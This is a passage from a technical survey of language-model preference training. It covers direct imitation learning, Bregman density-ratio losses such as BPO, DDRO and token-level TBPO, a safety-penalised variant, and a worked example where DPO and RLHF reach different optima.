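The good responses in this case are also the most common in the target. Reverse KL draws a limited policy towards common responses, whatever their reward. But in the running example, the most common preferred response is A, which has the lowest reward. If a policy could give only one response, its reverse KL to the preferred responses would be 0.75 for A, 1.00 for B and 1.84 for C, so mode-seeking imitation would lead it to give A.

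In the example, RLHF has a better target, which the shared-target account leaves out, so the direction of the divergence does not by itself explain why RLHF does better. The direction probably matters for real networks, which cannot match either target exactly.

### Direct imitation learning

Xiao and colleagues also propose direct imitation learning (DIL), a training method based on their account. It aims to minimise the reverse KL from the policy to the preferred responses, using losses that estimate the ratio between preferred and reference probabilities instead of assuming the Bradley–Terry model.

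DIL was compared with other methods using the UltraFeedback dataset, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four completions from various models scored by GPT-4. The preferred response is the highest-scoring one, and the rejected response is picked at random from the other three. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, for two base models. KTO is designed to learn from responses individually marked good or bad, while SLiC and CPO combine a comparison loss with a term that keeps good responses likely.

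| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 28.13% | 46.32% |
| DPO | 21.76% | 38.67% |
| KTO | 36.58% | 38.99% |
| SLiC | 33.74% | 48.82% |
| CPO | 33.06% | 46.93% |
| DIL | 32.19% | 48.98% |

DIL improved both models' performance on these problems, while DPO reduced it. DIL had the best result on Llama, slightly ahead of SLiC, but three other methods beat it on Mistral. DIL came first on all six benchmarks with Llama and on four with Mistral.

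The researchers also trained Pythia-2.8B on human preferences and used GPT-4 to judge the results. On summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), DIL beat the fine-tuned starting model 75.47% of the time, compared with 71.22% for DPO. On Anthropic's HH dialogues, the figures were 73.32% for DIL and 69.32% for DPO.

These results support DIL as a training method, but they are much weaker evidence that RLHF and DPO imitate preferred responses. Xiao and colleagues describe DPO as a special case of their framework, with the same target as DIL. If that is right, the target cannot be why DIL does better.

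Other differences could explain DIL's gains. DIL uses the average log probability per token, to avoid a bias towards longer responses, whereas standard DPO uses the total for the whole response. Xiao and colleagues credit part of the gain in maths to DIL's smaller decline in the probability of preferred responses. The scores of SLiC and CPO fit that explanation, since both methods protect the probability of good responses without using the imitation argument. The derivation of DIL also assumes that the rejected responses are samples from the reference model, but the UltraFeedback pairs come from a mixture of models.

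The win rates against the preferred responses themselves are harder to reconcile with imitation. A policy that reproduced those responses exactly would win half the time, but DIL won 60.25% of the time on TL;DR and 65.02% on HH, and DPO won 57.58% and 59.35%. The starting model had already received supervised training on the same responses, so the later training evidently added something else. The policies may have concentrated on the better part of the data, or learned a style that GPT-4 rates highly.

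### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Some related accounts treat preference training as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) classifies RLHF as online inverse reinforcement learning because it first infers a reward from a fixed set of human preferences and then trains the policy on newly generated responses. Generating these responses is simpler than acting in most environments because the effect of each action is known in advance, as each action adds a token to the text. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) review alignment research from this point of view in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*.

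Imitation describes RLHF well if the behaviour being imitated is how labellers choose between responses. The reward model learns to predict which response a labeller will pick, so it imitates their judgment. A policy trained on the reward model's scores can write responses that no labeller saw or could have written.

When models learn from demonstrations, the observed behaviour is the writing of responses. In *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), Sun and van der Schaar use expert demonstrations instead of preference pairs and train the policy to match the distribution of whole responses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a method that trains reward models from demonstrations, then uses them for reinforcement learning, adjusting the reward to the difficulty of each task.

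The PARED method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* infers an explicit reward from a small set of features of each response. A simple classifier learns to use those features to distinguish expert demonstrations from the policy's own samples, and its output is the reward. The researchers report improvements from using this reward both to choose among finished responses and to train the policy, with or without prior supervised fine-tuning. They also trained a single policy to adapt its answers to different audiences. PARED compares the expert's responses with the current policy's, rather than a preferred response with a rejected one, so the classifier can no longer tell the two apart once the policy matches the expert on every feature.

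Demonstrations alone cannot determine how large the reward gaps between responses are. Suppose an expert gives responses B and C equally often, while the reference model gives B three times as often as C. If the expert is the RLHF optimum for some reward, C's reward exceeds B's by 1.10 at a beta of 1 but by only 0.11 at a beta of 0.1, and the demonstrations are consistent with both. A developer who inferred the reward at a beta of 1 and then trained with a beta of 0.1 would get a policy that gives C about 20,000 times as often as B. With comparisons, how often labellers choose C over B determines the size of the gap under the Bradley–Terry model.

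## Density-ratio matching under Bregman divergences

Direct imitation learning (DIL) estimates how much more common each response is among the preferred responses than under the reference model, which statisticians call density-ratio estimation. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, argue that DPO also estimates a ratio, and that its loss belongs to a large family of losses with the same target. Their ratio compares the two possible rankings of a pair, whereas DIL's compares two distributions of responses. The formulas look almost the same, but a conclusion about one ratio may be false for the other.

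### Estimating a ratio from samples

Density-ratio estimation uses samples from two distributions over responses, $p$ and $q$, to estimate the ratio $p(y)/q(y)$. Direct methods fit the ratio itself, because estimating each distribution separately and dividing turns small errors in the estimate of $q$ into large errors in the ratio wherever $q$ is small.

The most common direct method of estimating the density ratio is to train a classifier to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, using equal numbers of each. In the three-response example, C makes up 16.0% of preferred responses and 4.0% of rejected ones. Given a C, the ideal classifier assigns a probability of 0.798 to "preferred". The odds are 0.798 to 0.202, or 3.95, which is the ratio of C's two frequencies before rounding.

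Other methods measure the error of an estimated ratio in other ways, and the Bregman divergence covers them all. It starts from a strictly convex function $h$, one whose graph curves upwards everywhere. If the true ratio is $a$ and the estimate is $b$, draw the tangent to the graph at $b$. The error is the height of the graph above that tangent at $a$:

$$B_h(a\,\|\,b) = h(a) - h(b) - h'(b)(a-b)$$

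The Bregman divergence is zero when the estimated density ratio is right and positive otherwise. Three choices of $h$, the convex function that defines the divergence, recur in this literature. One of them gives the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP).

| Method | $h(R)$ | Error if the true ratio is 0.368 and the estimate is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\tfrac12\big[R\log R-(1+R)\log(1+R)\big]$ | 0.076 |
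| KLIEP | $R\log R - R$ | 0.264 |
| Least squares | $(R-1)^2$ | 0.400 |

The total error averages $B_h$ over samples from $q$. This seems to require the true ratio, which is the unknown. But the true ratio multiplies $h'(R)$ in only one term that depends on the estimate $R$, and averaging $h'(R)\,p/q$ over $q$ is the same as averaging $h'(R)$ over $p$. Apart from a constant, the error is therefore

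$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[h'(R(y))R(y) - h(R(y))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[h'(R(y))\big]$$

Both averages can be computed from samples. Kim and colleagues credit Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2012) with unifying the older methods under this formula.

### Two ratios with one name

Bregman preference optimisation (BPO), the method of Kim and colleagues, works with pairs. Its data ratio is the odds against the recorded ranking:

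$$R_{\mathrm{data}}(y_w,y_l) = \frac{p(y_l\succ y_w)}{p(y_w\succ y_l)}$$

If a labeller preferred C to B, this is 0.269 divided by 0.731, or 0.368. The policy supplies its own estimate through the implicit rewards $s_\theta$:

$$R_\theta(y_w,y_l) = \exp\big(-(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l))\big) = \left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right]^{\beta}$$

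If a policy matches the data ratio for every pair, it has the same implicit reward gaps as the RLHF optimum, so it is the RLHF optimum.

DIL defines its ratio for a single response, dividing the response's frequency among preferred responses by its probability under the reference model. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) proposes DDRO, which also uses a ratio of response distributions but divides the rejected distribution by the preferred one.

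| Method | Ratio | Value in the example | Intended target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPO | Odds against the recorded ranking | 0.368 for C over B | RLHF optimum |
| DIL | Preferred to reference frequency | 1.60 for C | Distribution of preferred responses |
| DDRO | Rejected to preferred frequency | 0.253 for C | Distribution of preferred responses |

The test of the imitation argument showed that these two targets are far apart. Saying that preference training "matches density ratios" does not specify which one it optimises for.

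### Deriving the BPO loss

BPO minimises the average Bregman divergence between the data ratio and the policy's ratio over recorded comparisons:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(R_{\mathrm{data}}) - h(R_\theta) - h'(R_\theta)(R_{\mathrm{data}}-R_\theta)\big]$$

The term $h(R_{\mathrm{data}})$ does not depend on the policy, so it drops out. The term $h'(R_\theta)R_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the awkward one, since nobody knows the true odds for a pair. Multiplying the probability of a record by $R_{\mathrm{data}}$ gives the probability of the same pair with the opposite ranking. The average of this term therefore equals an average of $h'(R_\theta)$ over reversed records. Swapping the two names turns reversed records back into ordinary ones, and it also turns $R_\theta$ into $1/R_\theta$:

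$$\mathbb{E}\big[h'(R_\theta)R_{\mathrm{data}}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[h'(1/R_\theta)\big]$$

The unknown odds have gone, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[h'(R_\theta)R_\theta - h(R_\theta) - h'(1/R_\theta)\big]$$

For the logistic choice, $h'(R)=\tfrac12\log\frac{R}{1+R}$. The first two terms then come to $\tfrac12\log(1+R_\theta)$, and so does the last one, with its minus sign:

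$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+R_\theta)\big] = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l))\big]$$

This is the DPO loss described differently, as a check on B and C shows. An untrained policy has a ratio of 1 for this pair. Its logistic Bregman error is 0.076 when the labeller chose C and 0.206 when the labeller chose B, which averages to 0.111 over the labellers' choices. This average equals the KL divergence between a coin with probability 0.731 and a fair one, which is the quantity that reward fitting minimises.

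KLIEP gives the loss $R_\theta+\log R_\theta$ in the same way, and least squares gives $R_\theta^2-2/R_\theta$ plus a constant.

### One optimum, different weights

Write $\ell_h(R)$ for the loss on one record. If labellers choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $p$, and $R$ is the policy's ratio for that ranking, the expected loss on the pair is $p\,\ell_h(R)+(1-p)\,\ell_h(1/R)$. Its derivative simplifies to

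$$G_h(R)\Big[p-\frac{1-p}{R}\Big],\qquad G_h(R)=R\,h''(R)+\frac{1}{R^2}h''(1/R)$$

Because $h$ has a positive second derivative, $G_h$ is positive, so the derivative's sign depends only on the bracket, which doesn't contain $h$. For any choice of $h$, the expected loss therefore falls until $R$ reaches $(1-p)/p$ and rises afterwards. If a policy matches these odds on every pair, it minimises every loss in the family. Kim and colleagues prove this in general for an unrestricted policy.

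The function $h$ controls how strongly each record affects the update. For one record, gradient descent raises the log probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a strength proportional to $W_h(R)=R\,G_h(R)$. A ratio of 1 means that the policy predicts either choice with 50% probability, and a ratio of 0.01 means that it predicts the recorded choice with 99% probability.

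| Choice of $h$ | Loss on one record | Weight $W_h(R)$ | Weight at $R=1$ | Weight at $R=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+R)$ | $R/(1+R)$ | 0.5 | 0.0099 |
| KLIEP | $R+\log R$ | $1+R$ | 2 | 1.01 |
| Least squares | $R^2-2/R$ | $2R^2+2/R$ | 4 | 200 |

Once the policy predicts a record well, DPO's gradient on that record is close to zero. KLIEP's gradient is still about half its initial size, and the least-squares gradient is fifty times its initial size.

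The shared optimum depends on preferences following the Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier cycle, no policy can match all three ratios, and the weights determine which pairs the policy fits poorly. With pairs drawn from the reference model, the logistic function gives C a slightly higher reward than A, but least squares gives A a reward 0.04 higher than C's. So the choice of $h$ can change which response ranks first when Bradley–Terry fails, whereas it affects only how heavily each pair is weighted when the model holds. Real labellers do not follow Bradley–Terry exactly, so on real data different choices of $h$ share a target only approximately at best.

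### Pairs with a single label

The proof also relies on each pair being ranked both ways in the right proportions, which rarely happens in preference datasets. Responses are long, so two samples are almost never identical, and most pairs get a single label. For such a pair, only the recorded ranking contributes to the loss.

| Policy's ratio | Logistic | KLIEP | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
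| 0.368 (the true odds for C over B) | 0.313 | −0.63 | −5.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | −4.60 | −200 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −9.21 | −20,000 |

The DPO loss also keeps falling as the ratio shrinks, but it cannot go below zero, so shrinking the ratio further soon barely reduces it. The KLIEP and least-squares losses have no lower bound, so a policy can drive the whole training loss towards minus infinity by continually shrinking the ratio on one pair, even if the labeller's choice on that pair was unlikely.

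Reversed records prevent this in the population. If labellers judge C against B many times, the average KLIEP loss is 0.54 at the true ratio and 24.8 at a ratio of 0.01, where the 27% of labellers who choose B contribute a large loss. In real training, conflicting labels on similar pairs can partly substitute for reversed records, because one network handles all the pairs. How much this helps depends on the network and the data, and the theorem does not address it.

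Kim and colleagues observed large gradients when the ratio became very small, and stabilised training by treating any ratio below 0.01 as 0.01. A ratio held at this floor no longer changes with the policy, so the pair contributes no gradient. Training with clipping therefore minimises a different loss from the one in the proof.

Their preferred choice of $h$ is the scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), which has an adjustable exponent $\lambda$ (lambda):

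$$h(R)=\frac{R^{1+\lambda}-R}{4\lambda(\lambda+1)},\qquad W_h(R)=\frac{R^{\lambda+1}+R^{-\lambda}}{4}$$

The constant 4 makes the loss's weight on each record equal to DPO's at the start of training. The formula includes scaled versions of KLIEP (the limit as lambda goes to 0) and least squares (at 1). For any lambda of 0 or more, the loss on a once-labelled pair is again unbounded below. Between −1 and 0 it is bounded below, and at −0.5 it reduces to $\sqrt{R}$, the exponential loss used in boosting. A record that the policy already predicts with 99% probability has a weight of 0.05 at a lambda of −0.5, five times DPO's, and a weight of 63 at a lambda of 1.2.

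### When the two ratios agree

The two ratios agree when the preferred and rejected responses come independently from distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$. In that case, as Pukdee and colleagues prove, the Bradley–Terry reward is $\log(p_+(y)/p_-(y))$. The probability of a record is $p_+(y_w)\,p_-(y_l)$, so the odds that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ are

$$\frac{p_+(y_1)\,p_-(y_2)}{p_+(y_2)\,p_-(y_1)}=\frac{p_+(y_1)/p_-(y_1)}{p_+(y_2)/p_-(y_2)}$$

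This has the form that the Bradley–Terry model requires. Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse, that whenever a Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences in a dataset, some independently generated dataset has the same preferences. The original dataset need not be independently generated, and its reward need not equal the log ratio of the densities of its preferred and rejected responses.

The running example is such a case, so the log ratios of preferred to rejected frequencies give reward gaps of 0.91 and 0.90 instead of 1 and 1. Treating the preferred and rejected responses as two separate samples loses the information about which responses were paired. A preferred C may have been paired with A, which is easy to beat, or with B, which is harder.

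A developer who wants to teach a certain reward can use the theorem to construct the data, by choosing $p_-$ freely and then generating preferred responses with probability proportional to $p_-$ times the exponential of that reward. Developers can also use the theorem to work out what reward some existing datasets teach. Olmo 3, for example, uses pairs of answers from a larger and a smaller Qwen3 model. If the two models answered each prompt independently and nobody filtered the pairs afterwards, the reward is the log ratio of the larger model's probabilities to the smaller one's. It favours whatever the larger model does more often than the smaller one, including habits that no user asked for.

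### What DIL and DDRO estimate

DIL fits the policy's ratio $R(y)=\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ to the true ratio of preferred to reference frequencies. Multiplying the reference probabilities by the true ratio gives the distribution of preferred responses, which sums to 1. A language model's probabilities also sum to 1, so DIL needs no normaliser.

DIL loses this property when it uses rejected responses as its sample from the reference model. Its losses then have the following parts:

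| Choice of $h$ | Average over preferred responses | Average over rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+1/R)$ | $\log(1+R)$ |
| KLIEP | $-\log R$ | $R$ |
| Least squares | $-R$ | $\tfrac12R^2$ |

Even the logistic version is not DPO, because it scores each response separately, whereas DPO scores the difference within a pair.

These losses estimate the ratio of preferred to rejected frequencies, which is 0.646 for A, 1.601 for B and 3.945 for C. Multiplying these ratios by the reference probabilities gives 0.388, 0.480 and 0.395, which cannot be a policy's probabilities because they sum to 1.263. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.307, 0.380 and 0.312. DPO at beta 1 would have the same target if the rejected responses were shuffled among the pairs.

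DIL has no rescaling step, however. The policy has to add up to 1 throughout, so it settles for the closest fit it can manage, and "closest" depends on $h$. Minimising each loss over all possible policies in the example gives three different answers:

| Policy | A | B | C | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses (the intended target) | 0.471 | 0.369 | 0.160 | 0.540 |
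| DIL, logistic | 0.356 | 0.397 | 0.247 | 0.581 |
| DIL, KLIEP | 0.338 | 0.389 | 0.273 | 0.590 |
| DIL, least squares | 0.273 | 0.390 | 0.337 | 0.616 |
| RLHF optimum at beta 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 0.616 |

For DIL, the choice of $h$ changes the target even with unlimited data and labellers who follow Bradley–Terry. With the substitution, all three versions beat exact imitation, and least squares happens to come very close to the RLHF optimum. This may partly explain why DIL's models won more than half of their comparisons against the responses they were meant to imitate, although the pairs in those experiments did not all come from the reference model.

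Higuchi and Suzuki avoid the substitution. They assume that the reference model is a fixed mixture of preferred and rejected responses:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = t\,p_+ + (1-t)\,p_-$$

where $t$ is the share of responses that people mark as good. The unknown ratio $p_-/p_+$ can then be written in terms of the policy:

$$g_\theta=\frac{1}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\frac{t}{1-t}$$

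DDRO minimises the Bregman divergence between this ratio and the true ratio. It needs a set of good responses and a set of bad ones, which don't have to be paired. In DDRO's implementation, which uses the logistic choice of divergence, the loss is $\log(1+g_\theta)$ averaged over the good responses plus $\log(1+1/g_\theta)$ averaged over the bad ones. The running example satisfies the assumption exactly with $t = 1/2$, because every pair from the reference model adds one response to each set. DDRO's target is therefore the distribution of preferred responses, as intended.

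Higuchi and Suzuki's main claim for the method is that it is statistically consistent. With enough data, it converges to the distribution of preferred responses whether or not people's preferences follow Bradley–Terry, whereas DPO has no such guarantee when they don't. The claim is correct under their assumption, but matching that distribution is a less ambitious goal. In the cycle, DDRO would converge to 0.64, 0.25 and 0.11, which is close to the reference model's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The formula for $g_\theta$ must also stay positive, so the policy can never give a response more than $1/t$ times as often as the reference model does. With pairs, this limit is a factor of two, which applies to any exact imitation of preferred responses.

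The mixture assumption requires $t$ to be the same for every prompt, so it fails if users approve of 90% of answers to easy questions and 20% of answers to hard ones. The full DDRO loss also includes a KL penalty to prevent forgetting, and this penalty pulls the optimum back towards the reference model. Higuchi and Suzuki report that DDRO matches or outperforms KTO, another method for unpaired data, and nearly matches or beats DPO even when they split paired datasets into unpaired data.

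### How well BPO works

Kim and colleagues compared members of the BPO family on Anthropic's HH dialogues, using Pythia-2.8B with GPT-4 as the judge. They also measured entropy, which is higher when a model's answers are more varied. Unlike BPO, the f-DPO losses replace the KL drift penalty with another divergence, which changes the optimal policy. The f-PO losses change the divergence between the policy and the RLHF optimum, but the lower-compute version for paired data does not always target that optimum.

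| Loss | Win rate against preferred responses | Win rate against the fine-tuned model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 33.5% | – | 3.508 |
| DPO | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.801 |
| BPO, KLIEP | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.901 |
| BPO, least squares | 50.5% | 72.5% | 2.908 |
| BPO, SBA | 57.0% | 77.0% | 3.010 |
| f-DPO, chi-squared | 53.5% | 72.0% | 2.369 |
| f-PO, Jensen–Shannon | 54.5% | 76.0% | 2.531 |

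The best f-DPO and f-PO losses had higher win rates than DPO but gave less varied answers. SBA improved on DPO in both win rate and variety. If DPO and SBA share a target, this gain must come from how training approaches it. Kim and colleagues argue that it does, because real training doesn't reach the optimum and so the weight a loss gives each example affects the result.

The evidence for a difference between individual losses is weak, though. Each figure is based on only 100 test prompts, too few to detect moderate differences. The 57.0% is also the highest win rate among eight values of lambda. The win rate rose from 48.0% at lambda = −0.5 to 57.0% at 1.2, then fell to 46.0% at 3.

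At a lambda of 0, the SBA loss and its unscaled version differ only by a constant factor of 4, yet one model won 48.5% of the time and the other 53.5%. Differences of five points can evidently come from step size or chance, even when the relative weighting of records is the same. At lambdas of 1.2 and above, training with the unscaled loss failed.

On summaries of Reddit posts, using the larger GPT-J, SBA beat the preferred summaries 61.0% of the time and DPO did so 47.0% of the time. The gap was bigger here, again with 100 test examples. Lambda was −0.5, which had brought no gain on the dialogues.

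The main result is for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare the model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' bias towards long answers.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 35.2% |
| SimPO | 53.7% | 47.5% | 36.5% |
| BPO | 55.9% | 51.5% | 38.0% |

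The fair comparison is with SimPO, because the BPO model used SimPO's ratio. SimPO has no reference model. Its loss compares the average log probability per token of the two responses and includes a fixed target margin between them. Its optimum is not the RLHF optimum, so the 55.9% doesn't measure whether BPO gets closer to that policy. Changing the weights on SimPO's records, with lambda at −0.5, raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.2 points and the raw win rate by 4.0 points. BPO's raw win rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On Arena-Hard, the 95% confidence interval for BPO runs from 35.5% to 39.7% and includes SimPO's score. With Mistral-7B, BPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 19.1% when built on DPO, which is a cleaner test of the theory, and from 21.5% to 23.7% when built on SimPO.

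### Ratios for single tokens

A language model chooses one token at a time, but DPO and BPO compare whole responses. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies ratio matching at each step. Its method, token-level Bregman preference optimisation (TBPO), lines up the preferred and rejected responses and compares their next tokens at each position. A token's score is the expected reward if the reference model finishes the response from there.

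The complication is that the two tokens follow different text. In DPO the normaliser $Z$ cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Here each beginning has its own normaliser, and the ratio needs a correction:

$$R_\theta^t=\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w^t)}{\pi_\theta(y_w^t)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l^t)}\cdot\frac{Z_l^t}{Z_w^t}\right]^{\beta}$$

Each probability is for the next token, given the prompt and the response so far. The normalisers $Z_w^t$ and $Z_l^t$ measure how promising the two partial responses already are. If the preferred response was ahead before this token, correcting for the normalisers stops the token from getting all the credit. One version, TBPO-Q, trains a small extra network to predict the normalisers. The other, TBPO-A, scores tokens by their advantage over the average next token and estimates a KL divergence instead. The loss is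 the BPO loss averaged over steps, up to the length of the shorter response.

The stepwise preferences are an assumption, because no labeller compared individual tokens. Nguyen and colleagues define the probability that one beginning of a response beats another as the product of the stepwise probabilities. If the preferred response has a 0.731 probability of winning each of two steps, it wins overall with probability 0.534 and loses with probability 0.072. In the remaining 39% of cases the steps disagree, which a label on the whole response can't represent. Nguyen and colleagues describe the method as a surrogate for whole-response preferences, which seems right. The proof that it recovers the best policy at every step holds only within the assumed model.

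They trained models with it on versions of UltraFeedback, then tested them on six benchmarks of general ability, including school maths and common-sense reasoning. The baselines included BPO with the SBA function.

| Method | Mistral 7B, average | Llama 3 8B, average |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| BPO | 58.29 | 65.72 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
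| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |

BPO scored slightly below DPO on both models. These benchmarks measure ability rather than a judge's preference, so the result does not contradict the win rates of Kim and colleagues, but it does not support a general advantage for SBA either. Since TBPO uses the same kind of function, its gains probably come from working token by token. The maths scores rose most clearly over DPO on Mistral, from 34.87% to 39.34% with TBPO-Q.

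### Adding safety to the ratio

An overlapping team extends BPO to data in which every response also has a label for safe or unsafe. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, subtract a penalty $\kappa$ from the reward of any unsafe response. Suppose C is unsafe in the running example and the penalty is 3. The rewards become 0, 1 and −1, and the optimum at beta 1 becomes 0.413, 0.562 and 0.025. Labellers still judge only helpfulness and still prefer C to B, so the penalty has to enter through the policy's ratio:

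$$R_\theta=\exp\big(-(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l))-\kappa(u_w-u_l)\big)$$

where $u$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The rest of the BPO derivation goes through unchanged. With the logistic function, the result is the loss of an earlier method, SafeDPO. Nguyen and colleagues point out that SafeDPO's safety margin, which its inventors had added as a heuristic, follows from the penalised reward.

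Bregman safety optimisation (BSO), the method used in training, departs from this derivation. A large penalty makes the loss numerically unstable, so BSO edits the data first. It swaps the two responses if only the preferred one is unsafe, and drops the pair if both are. The safe response is then the winner in every remaining pair that contains an unsafe one. As with any unanimous preference, the loss on these pairs pushes the losing response towards a probability of zero, whatever the penalty is. An infinite penalty would give the same policy, which may well be what a developer wants. But the penalty in the loss now only weights examples and no longer sets the target.

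In the paper's main setting, the penalty is 30 and lambda is 0.2. At the start of training, a safe winner paired with an unsafe loser has a ratio of $e^{30}$, and SBA gives the pair a weight of about $10^{15}$, compared with 0.5 for a pair of safe responses. The training code limits the overall size of each gradient, which keeps training from diverging. But in any batch that contains such a pair, the other pairs have almost no effect on the update at first.

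BSO was used to train two small models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Separate reward and cost models scored the answers to about 3,000 test prompts. On both models, BSO scored higher than SafeDPO, Safe RLHF and another baseline in helpfulness and in the share of harmless answers. It also did better when DeepSeek-V4 judged the Llama model's answers. The comparison with SafeDPO is the most relevant to Bregman divergences because SafeDPO is the logistic member of the same family.

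The advantage depends on careful tuning. On the Qwen model, Nguyen and colleagues tried penalties from 5 to 50 and found the best balance at 30. Harmlessness dropped at penalties of 40 and above. They also varied lambda from 0 to 1 and found that 0.2 worked best. Performance declined gradually up to 0.5, and both helpfulness and harmlessness fell sharply from 0.6.

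## When DPO and RLHF have different optima

DPO and RLHF share a target distribution if four premises hold: labellers follow Bradley–Terry, the policy can take any form, the comparisons link all the responses, and training fully minimises the population loss. If only the Bradley–Terry premise fails, the two methods still share a target, because an unrestricted policy and an unrestricted reward model fit the same imperfect reward. The other three premises therefore matter more here. Researchers disagree about whether the equivalence also needs a fifth premise, about which response the RLHF optimum makes more likely.

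### A policy class that is too small

A language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, so it cannot represent every distribution over them. Gopalan and colleagues work out what DPO does when no policy in the class has the true reward as its implicit reward. Suppose that labellers follow Bradley–Terry for a reward $r$, and that $n(y,y')$ is the number of times they compare $y$ with $y'$. At the minimum of the population loss, the policy's implicit reward is

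$$s_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \arg\min_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\sum_{\{y,y'\}} n(y,y')\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(\sigma(r(y)-r(y')))\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\sigma(s(y)-s(y')))\big)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express. This is the same kind of projection as reward fitting, but with fewer candidates, so the counts can affect the result even when labellers follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

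Their example has one prompt and three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0, so the second response is the best. The reference model gives each of them a third of the time. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Any change that makes the first response more common therefore makes the second less common, and one number sets all three reward gaps:

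| Comparison | True reward gap | Gap the policy can express |
|---|---|---|
| First over third | 1 | $\beta\theta$ |
| Second over third | 2 | $-\beta\theta$ |
| Second over first | 1 | $-2\beta\theta$ |

A positive $\theta$ fits the first row, and a negative one fits the other two. If the dataset has 50 comparisons of the first and third responses for every 5 of each other pair, the first row outweighs the other two, and DPO with beta 1 gives a $\theta$ of 0.40. The trained model gives the best response less often than the reference model does, and its average reward is lower. More labels would not help, because this calculation already uses the exact choice probabilities. Changing beta would not help either, because it changes the size of $\theta$ but not its sign.

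The next table adds the best policy in the class, the one with the highest RLHF objective (the penalised reward) at beta 1. It also includes AuxDPO, the fix Gopalan and colleagues propose.

| Policy | $\theta$ | Probabilities of the three responses | Average reward | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DPO, unequal counts | 0.40 | 0.472, 0.212, 0.316 | 0.896 | 0.844 |
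| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.205, 0.481, 0.314 | 1.167 | 1.109 |
| AuxDPO, either dataset | −0.50 | 0.186, 0.507, 0.307 | 1.199 | 1.121 |
| Best policy in the class | −1.00 | 0.091, 0.664, 0.245 | 1.418 | 1.154 |

RLHF with the correct reward cannot end up with a lower average reward than the reference model, however small the policy class is. The reference model's drift penalty is zero, so its score on the RLHF objective is its average reward. The best policy in the class scores at least as much, and its average reward is at least as high as its score.

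DPO fails in this example once comparisons of the first and third responses are about 3.65 times as common as those of each of the other two pairs. Sampling pairs from the reference model would never produce such a dataset, because that model gives the three responses equally often. Sampling from the reference model also helps more generally. For small reward gaps, each KL term in the projection is close to one eighth of the squared error in the gap. With pairs from the reference model, DPO then minimises the variance of the reward error over that model's responses, which leads to the same policy as RLHF at a large beta. The failure therefore requires both a limited policy and an unsuitable set of pairs. Developers who pair answers from other models could meet both conditions.

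### AuxDPO

AuxDPO gives each response in the data an extra adjustable number, $\delta(y)$, and adds it to the implicit reward in the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)+\delta(y_w)-\delta(y_l)\big), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]=0$$

The gradient is taken with respect to the policy's parameters, at the reference model. Without the constraint, the offsets could fit every label without any change to the policy. The constraint allows only offsets that, to a first approximation, would not move the RLHF optimum if added to the reward. The approximation becomes accurate as beta grows.

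In the three-response example, the constraint makes the offsets of the first and second responses equal. The true rewards then split into two parts:

$$(1,\;2,\;0) = (-0.5,\;0.5,\;0) + (1.5,\;1.5,\;0)$$

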